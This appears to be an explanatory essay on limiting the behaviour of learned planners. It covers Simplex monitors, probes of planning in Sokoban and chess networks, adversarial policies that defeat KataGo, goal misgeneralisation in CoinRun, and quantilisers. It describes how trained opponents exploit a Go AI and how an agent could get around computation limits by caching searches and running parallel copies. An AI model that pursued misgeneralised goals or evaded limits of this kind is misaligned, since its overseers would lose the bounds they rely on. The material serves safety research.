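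The method treats each trip as one jump from the starting point to the target and omits the states in between. Engineers can use it to show which targets the robot will pursue and whether it will eventually reach its goal, provided the planner's plans reach their targets, but not what happens on the way. A delivery robot with a perfectly predictable list of destinations might still go through a fire door to reach one of them. To rule that out, the engineer has to forbid fire doors in the planner itself.

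### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, enforces the bound with components separate from the agent's complex controller. That controller normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. The monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller before the machine reaches a state where the simpler controller could no longer keep it safe. A shield, by contrast, can correct one action and leave the original controller in charge.

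Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and its simple controller does nothing except brake, at 1 metre per second per second. From top speed it stops in 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor can therefore let the complex controller drive as long as the nearest obstacle is at least 2.3 metres away, which leaves a margin of 10 centimetres. (A monitor that also measured the robot's speed could let it get closer when it was moving slowly.)

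The proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, the sensor detects it and the brakes work. Its only assumption about the complex controller is that it cannot exceed the top speed or interfere with the monitor. As with a shield, the bound therefore holds whether the complex controller is a table, a planner or a network that keeps learning while in use.

Simplex needs a simple controller that can keep the machine safe whatever state the machine is in when that controller takes over. Braking works for a slow robot but not for an aircraft in flight. ACAS X sometimes has no advisory that meets Jeannin and colleagues' safety condition.

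Deep Space One had a similar but cruder safeguard. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. Nayak and colleagues concluded that, with this safeguard, Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processing time or communication capacity, or by sending improper commands. The safeguard could not keep the experiment running. During the deadlock the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, so a monitor that checked only for danger would have had nothing to respond to.

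## Game-playing networks that learned to plan without a planner

The engineers who built Remote Agent knew which part of it did the planning, because they had written that part themselves. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so it might plan even if its code contains no planner. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the training algorithm the base optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network it produces usually does no optimising of its own, but training could produce a network that itself runs a search. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and warn that safety properties of the base optimiser may not carry over to it.

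A mesa-optimiser would undermine a restriction to reactive plans, because the agent would still compare possible futures at run time. Millidge doubted that a network could search much in a single pass. Researchers have since examined the internals of several game-playing networks to test this.

### A Sokoban network with no model of the game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

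In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels using only reward, with no model of the game and no search program. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries memory from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, compared with 84% for an agent designed to run forward simulations.

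The researchers then gave the trained network up to ten extra steps at the start of each level, during which its actions had no effect. The board and the weights stayed the same, yet its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Extra steps would not improve a lookup table's results, so this suggests that the network was using them for further computation.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by how an agent behaves, regardless of how it works internally. Their definition leaves open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

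### Reading and editing the plan

To settle this, Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internal activity of a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the network would store, for each square, the direction it would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not push one off.

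They tested the guess with a linear probe, a simple formula for reading a fact from a network's activity. At each square, one layer of the network holds 32 numbers. The probe combines them into five weighted totals, one for each of the four directions and one for "never", and the largest total is its answer. The probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly. The decoded directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate while the network waited. In some levels, the decoded route first ran through a blocked passage, then changed to a longer way round.

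Bush and colleagues then altered the network's plan. They built two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the player could take a short or a long route, and in the other, a box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for a direction to the first square of the long route. Editing the player's route in the third layer made the network take the long route and solve the level in 98.8% of cases. Editing a box's route made it push the box the long way and solve the level in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. Since the edit specified only the start of the long route, the network must have computed the rest of the route.

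*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes similar tests on harder levels, run at about the same time. The network's plan is still forming during the first few moves, but after that a probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. An observer who can read the network's activity can therefore forecast much further ahead than the delivery robot's eight-row table allows. Such a forecast is easier in Sokoban than in an office building, because nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player moves it.

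Their edits controlled the network's behavior less reliably than the probe predicted it. Changing the stored direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in only 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the edit worked for at least one that did not trap the box. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, so an operator who redirects such an agent once can't assume it will stay redirected.

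The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan improved about 60% faster during these loops than at other times, and that six waiting steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early loops. Training had apparently taught the network to take extra time to plan. After a loop, the board looks the same as before, but the network's memory has changed, so its next move may be different. Someone who sees only the board therefore cannot predict the move, even if they know what the agent did the last time the board looked that way.

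### How the weights build a route

The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network's weights construct a plan. This helps distinguish planning from lookup, because a decoded plan could also come from a network that had stored a route for every kind of level. Of the 96 grids of numbers in the network's layers, 59 store parts of routes. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right.

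Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target. The network first marks "right" at the box and at the square just before the target. On each pass, another set of weights extends these marks by one square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until they meet. If a wall blocks the route, it produces a negative number, which the same weights carry back along the route. The marks for "right" then fade, and the network can switch to another route, perhaps down and around the wall. If two routes are equally good, the marks for each direction suppress those for the other until only one route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

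Erasing the stored values in the 59 route grids reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing those in the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. Adjusting these weights is roughly like adjusting a planner's horizon, although the researchers had to examine the network's internals to find them.

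The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. In 2024 some of them had concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search, because they found no sign that it gave each plan a value and chose the highest. The later work found competing routes and a way of choosing between them. But the strength of a route's marks doesn't measure its length, even though the training reward penalised every step. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect to the target first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

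Whether that counts as optimisation depends on how strictly one defines the term. The definition matters less for predicting the agent, since either way the network assembles routes that nobody stored in it.

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

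### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network that proposes moves. The network proposes each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, with no memory of earlier moves. They looked for signs of the third move in a sequence, the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.

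The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied its activity for one square from the altered run into the original. If the output changed a lot, the activity for that square held information the network relied on. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

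To make look-ahead likely, Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, about 22,500 out of 900,000. They followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a great deal between positions.

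The puzzles that Leela fails suggest that a network's internal plan can be a poor guide to its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles where the correct move was the network's top choice at some intermediate layer, but later layers replaced it, often with a quieter move. Most of the abandoned solutions sacrificed a piece, and nearly half led to checkmate. The same tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

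Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had given the network a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted its activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An observer who had correctly decoded the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all of them.

### Planning a rhyme

Evidence from language models is more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, so it could in principle wait until the end of a line to choose the rhyme. The researchers found activity representing candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to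 a different rhyme, which suggests that the planned ending had shaped the words before it.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt the researchers examined, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input. The experiment shows that a language model can plan one line ahead when the task rewards planning, but not how often it does so in other tasks. Networks can also solve problems without a general method. Sandmann and colleagues, for example, cite 2025 work in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

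### What chess programs lose without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured how well a network can play chess without help from a search program. They used the chess engine Stockfish to score every legal move in positions from 10 million games, which produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the one with the highest score, so it still compares options, but only one move deep.

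The program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people in fast online games. It reached 2299 against other programs, perhaps partly because people resign lost positions while programs play on. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included two other systems, each with and without its search program.

| Player | Search program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
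|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added 440 Elo points to Leela's value network. A player with that advantage can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−440/400)), or about 93% of the available points. The transformer is 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that trained it, but a network alone could do better. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) note in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that Ruoss and colleagues were trying to copy a search algorithm, not to play as strongly as possible.

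Because the transformer chooses each move afresh, it sometimes draws games it should have won. If it can force checkmate in three moves or in five, both options score close to 100%. It may start on one and switch to the other on the next turn, because it keeps no record of which mate it was pursuing. The program therefore needed some help from search to finish its games. Whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, choose among them.

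Sokoban shows a similar trade-off between accuracy and time. A larger version of Guez and colleagues' network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes. A tree-search program guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours.

These comparisons measure how much weaker play becomes without the search program, but removing planning altogether may weaken it more. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the transformer may look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. When Ruoss and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and increased the layers from four to eight, puzzle accuracy rose from 40.5% to 79.5%. More layers leave room for more steps of look-ahead, but a two-layer network scored 54.7%, better than the four-layer one, so depth alone doesn't explain the results. A chess player that never looked ahead at all might be much weaker.

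### Written reasoning as search

A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in sequence. If the network writes down its result, the next pass can read it and continue from there. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words, one per pass, can carry out up to 100,000 steps in sequence. The text also records which options the network has tried and how they turned out.

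In the switch-and-lamp version of Jonsson and Bäckström's proof, ten switches have 2^10 = 1,024 settings, probably too many for a network to check in turn in one pass. But a network that can write can put down a setting, check it against the list of clauses, note that it fails, and move on to the next. Each step is simple enough for a single pass. At 50 words per setting, trying them all takes about 51,000 words. Twenty switches would take over 50 million words, so the problem is still hard, but writing lets the network spend longer on it than a small, fast reactive plan can.

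Language models sold as "reasoning models" work this way. Sandmann and colleagues, following François Chollet, describe such a model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's changes of route with the written self-corrections of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning. Developers also train models on the chains of thought that led to correct answers, so that a model is more likely to respond first with what it once found by search.

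People can read written reasoning, whereas finding the Sokoban network's plan took probes and a good guess about what to look for. But that reasoning may not determine the model's answer. Leela's late layers can discard a checkmate that its earlier layers had found, and Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which late layers similarly overrode correct answers.

### Telling lookup from planning

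Researchers cannot tell from a network's inputs and outputs alone whether it plans, because a large enough lookup table would give the same responses as any single-pass network with fixed weights. They therefore have to combine several tests.

The simplest test for planning is to give the agent extra time. If it does better after more computation on the same input, it is doing more than looking up an answer. This test works for a network that has a memory or writes out intermediate steps, but not for Leela's network, which makes a single pass and can't use the extra time.

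Probes alone can mislead. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could predict the Sokoban player's direction fairly well, with a score of 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but editing that information changed the player's action in only 7% of cases. The information was in the network's activity, but the probe had not found the form the network used. A convincing test is therefore to change one part of the supposed plan and check whether the agent rearranges the rest to fit, as the Sokoban network did when it took the long route.

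Testing in situations unlike the training data also helps, because stored responses are least likely to fit there. Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban network on levels where walls appeared and disappeared during play, and it revised its decoded routes. To establish search in the stricter sense, researchers need to find at least two candidate plans inside the network and the mechanism that chooses between them. The analysis of the Sokoban weights comes closest to this.

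Negative results are harder to interpret, because a probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. A developer who finds no plan in a large network cannot certify that the network only retrieves stored responses, and has little reason to assume that it will stay close to its past behaviour. If a network is small enough to check, a solver such as Reluplex can prove bounds on its output that hold whether its weights store responses or carry out a search.

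## Learned Go and maze policies outside their training conditions

Millidge expected a learned policy to stay close to its past behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The Go program KataGo is a demanding test because it plays better than any human and anyone can run its network with or without search.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and the game ends when both players pass. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both outputs to compare possible sequences of moves. Go programmers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional without search, and stronger than any human player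 beyond about 128 visits.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers trained it against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as it improved.

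The first opponent won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the opponent ended the game by passing too. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, an area containing enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so KataGo lost. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

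Passing when far ahead is ordinary play, so KataGo's final move was in one sense close to its past behaviour. It was a familiar response to a position KataGo had misjudged, and this similarity did not prevent the loss.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first opponent lost all 1,600 games against this patched version. They repeated the training against it and got a second opponent with a different attack, which gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The second opponent was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search.

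Neither opponent is good at Go. A novice on the research team easily beat the second one, although *Human games*, a page on the project's website, notes that the opponent was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. Nothing in KataGo's record against strong players indicated that it would lose to an opponent this weak.

### How much search helped

Wang and colleagues also tested both opponents against KataGo with search. The table gives the opponents' win rates against KataGo without the rule on passing.

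| KataGo's visits per move | First opponent (early pass) | Second opponent (ring) |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | – |
| 32 | about 0% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97.3% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

A little search was enough to stop the early passes, presumably because KataGo had to look only a move or two ahead to see the game end in a loss. The ring attack still won most games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. (The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they are approximate.)

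KataGo's search relies on the same network to judge the positions where it stops looking. If the ring is captured only after those positions, the network's misjudgment carries over into the search. Wang and colleagues examined ten lost games at the last point where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, it chose a wrong move in all ten. With 50,000 visits, it ranked a correct move first in five of them, and with 500,000, in eight. These games were against an earlier version of the second opponent. After more training against deeper search, the opponent tended to make its decisive move longer before the capture, so KataGo needed more search to detect the threat.

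The falling win rates may overstate how much search improves KataGo's judgement. With more search, KataGo might just form fewer rings, and the opponent also predicts its moves less accurately. Even so, the comparison doesn't support removing search to make the program safer, since the network alone lost to both opponents and the network with search lost to only one. Search also didn't make the program's failures easy to foresee, because an engineer who knew only KataGo's average strength, with or without search, would have expected it to beat both opponents.

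### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the second opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and 5 of 142 against a third, ELF OpenGo. Both programs were playing at a level that even the best humans almost never beat. A Go expert on the research team studied the opponent's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

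The weakness therefore existed in more than one set of weights, but an attack that worked on one version didn't always work on another. As the first opponent specialised in beating the latest version of KataGo, its win rate against an earlier version fell to about 22%. Testing one version of a policy can miss an error in the next version, even if that version plays better.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

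In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, KataGo needed only 32 visits to win all 50 test games against the original ring attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the new version playing at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these two, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

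| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attacks, December 2023 version | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known attacks, December 2023 version | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from known attacks, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
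| Nine rounds of attack and defence | long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets its opponent take two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computation. But the defended programs didn't generalise from the rings they had practised against to slightly different ones, which people find no harder to handle. Finding attacks during the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the program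 could practise against.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if it kept updating during use as its attackers adapted. This could fix weaknesses faster, but each update would need new tests, just as retraining an ACAS Xu network requires new proofs.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

KataGo was still playing to win when it lost its rings of stones. A policy can also keep its skills but use them for something its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation. Its main example is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was against the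 wall at the far right.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It picked up the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often.

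They found similar failures in other games:

- A mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, though it needed only half.

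These networks had no search program and no memory of earlier moves. The CoinRun agent ran to the right in both training and the test, so its behaviour stayed close to what it had learned, consistent with Millidge's argument. An observer who saw only the training levels could have expected it either to keep running right or to collect the coin, since both predictions fitted every level, but only the first would have been correct in the test.

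In CoinRun, training also gave the network an estimate of future reward, but this didn't show which forecast to trust. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an observer relying on it might have concluded that the agent was heading there.

### Which failure threatens a bound

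A policy that becomes incompetent dies, gets stuck or acts at random. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails when they change the image contrast. They consider failures in which the agent stays competent potentially more dangerous, because the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

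Accidents can still break a behavioural bound, as when one wrong advisory from ACAS X puts two aircraft on a collision course. But for harms that take many correct steps, it matters more whether a policy acts at random or competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the delivery robot could carry a confidential parcel out of the building only by making 20 correct choices in a row, each from four moves. Moving at random, it would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If it had learned to head for daylight competently, it might succeed every time. Its developers therefore can't assume that unfamiliar conditions will make it too clumsy to do much damage.

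KataGo's losses complicate this, because an opponent can have the skill to bring about a bad outcome even when the agent doesn't. KataGo would rarely lose a huge ring of stones by accident, but its attacker set up that loss over dozens of moves. If other people can choose the situations an agent faces, its developers have to allow for the worst errors it can make as well as the likely ones.

Making the agent more capable may reduce its clumsy mistakes but help it pursue the wrong objective more effectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers this possibility for a planner whose model of the world improves while its learned objective stays biased. A shield can guard against both kinds of failure.

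### Forecasting errors before release

Developers can look for such errors before release. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for game situations in which a trained policy does badly. It is faster than the attacks on KataGo because it doesn't require training an opponent. It finds examples of errors but doesn't prove that there are no others.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses why ordinary training can miss these errors. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in those mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others. Its average reward is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible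 average may therefore produce this policy, which could earn nothing where the cheese is never in the corner. The analysis shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the large improvement in CoinRun from placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels.

They propose training for the worst case instead. A policy's regret in a maze is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward the policy gets. Training then looks for a policy π that minimises

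max_θ [ V*(θ) − V(π; θ) ]

where θ is a maze, V*(θ) is the best possible expected reward in it, and V(π; θ) is what the policy earns on average. If the policy can see which maze it is in, some policy has zero regret in all of them. A policy within 0.01 of this ideal loses at most 0.01 in any maze, and so in any mixture of mazes.

This bounds the lost reward, but only in mazes the trainers could generate, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the rare ones. It also requires an adversary that finds the worst mazes. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-based training methods led to fewer failures than ordinary training but did not always prevent them. Tseng and colleagues met the same practical limit in Go, where a new attacker found a long ring that nine rounds of attacks had missed.

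A third approach uses the way an agent was trained to forecast which goal it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some agents learned to reach one object, and others learned to reach one and then another. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, 100 times per pair.

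Brown and Young first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent. They gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores. Under this model, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs held out when fitting them. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about unfamiliar pairs.

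Next, they predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their model tracks ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. It uses the same 57 settings for every agent, while each agent has 4.8 million weights. After they fitted the model to agents trained on one object, it also made useful predictions about agents trained on two. Those agents often still valued features of the first object, so a developer who looked only at the last stage of training would miss part of what they pursued.

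The predictions were imperfect, and they cover only simple mazes and one type of network. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour, even though both teams used convolutional networks. A developer would therefore need data from agents very similar to the one she wants to release. She could then use the predictions to choose a better training sequence, but not to bound the agent's behaviour.

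## Planners with limits on how far they may search or optimise

Removing the planner doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, since KataGo's network and the CoinRun agent both failed badly even without a search program. The main alternative is to keep the planner and limit it. LeCun's guardrails and the Simplex monitor limit which states a planner can take a machine into. Developers can also limit the planning itself, by restricting how many steps ahead the planner looks, how much computation it uses, or how strongly it favours the highest-scoring plan.

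### Limits on depth and computation

If the delivery robot's planner looks only three steps ahead, it has 4^3 = 64 sequences to compare, and a person could list them all. It can't discover that the fire door leads to a shortcut, because the benefit comes many steps later. But it can't find its way to an office fifty squares away either. Developers usually deal with this by adding a value estimate, a function V that scores how promising each state is. A planner that looks one step ahead then picks

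argmax_a [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that action a leads to.

Suppose the developers trained V on simulated deliveries, and the fastest ones went through the fire door. V is then higher for squares closer to the door, and the robot follows the whole shortcut without looking past the next square. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that an agent that optimises only one step ahead is optimal over the whole task if its value estimate equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to earn. Ruoss and colleagues' chess program, which looked only one move ahead, reached grandmaster level in much the same way. With a good value estimate, a depth limit moves the long-range optimisation into training but doesn't remove it.

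Even without a value estimate, limiting how far ahead a planner looks doesn't limit how long the effects of its actions last. A robot that props a fire door open to save one step may leave it open all night. Results also don't change steadily with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would have this effect. An engineer who has tested a planner at one horizon therefore can't assume that a slightly different horizon will give similar results.

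Limits on computation have other loopholes. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that an agent can store the result of one search and use it in the next. It can also train its network to reproduce a plan it found by search, so that producing it again takes very little computation. Several copies of an agent can also search in parallel. A robot allowed to search for only one second per decision could still, over a month, accumulate plans that no one-second search would find.

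### Choosing at random among the better plans

Another approach limits how hard the planner optimises, however far ahead it looks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists this as an open problem called "mild optimization". For example, an AI told to paint one car pink should paint the car and stop, without going to extremes to raise its score.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives a probability γ(a) for each plan a. For the delivery robot, γ might describe the routes that human couriers take. The quantiliser ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top plans whose probabilities under γ add up to q, and picks one of them at random with probability proportional to γ(a).

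Each plan that the quantiliser keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, and the rest get probability zero. A plan on the boundary gets something in between. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks plan a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

for every plan. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantiliser's expected cost is

Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ_a [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ_a γ(a) c(a)

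so it is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base. Suppose one courier route in a million leads to a disaster. If c is 1 for those routes and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. At q = 0.01, that probability is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000.

The developers don't have to know what c is, so this bound, unlike a list of forbidden strategies, also covers unforeseen harms, provided they are rare under the base.

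The bound also applies to the earlier program, which kept the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers from a language model and so gave a harmful one about 63% of the time. If it instead picks at random from the ten highest-scoring answers, it gives a harmful one at most 10% of the time, because the batch contains one harmful answer on average and each answer has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked.

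Changing q moves the agent between imitation and full optimisation. At q = 1, the robot copies the couriers. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring route that has any probability under the base. In the disaster example, the bound reaches 100% at q = 0.000001, so it offers no protection.

Taylor also showed that no other method gets a higher expected utility while keeping the same limit for every possible cost. If a method made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, a cost that fell only on that plan would exceed the limit. The highest expected utility therefore comes from raising the probability of the best plans to γ(a)/q and dropping the others, which is what a quantiliser does.

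This bound is weaker than the behavioural bounds in earlier sections because it makes most bad plans unlikely without excluding them. It excludes only plans with zero probability under the base distribution, which a quantiliser never picks at any q. A quantiliser chooses at random, so an observer can't predict its next route by rerunning the search, but does know that the route will be one a courier might have taken.

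### When the quantiliser's bound fails to protect

The base distribution has to be safe already. If couriers take the fire door on 1% of their trips and that route is the fastest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may take it every time. Developers would also have to train a network to estimate the base distribution from examples, and a network trained on courier routes may give the wrong probabilities in a building it hasn't seen. An author replying to a reader in the newsletter of the research group Forethought called training a quantiliser an open problem.

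The cap also applies to good plans. If only one courier plan in a billion contains a brilliant solution, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of picking it on each attempt.

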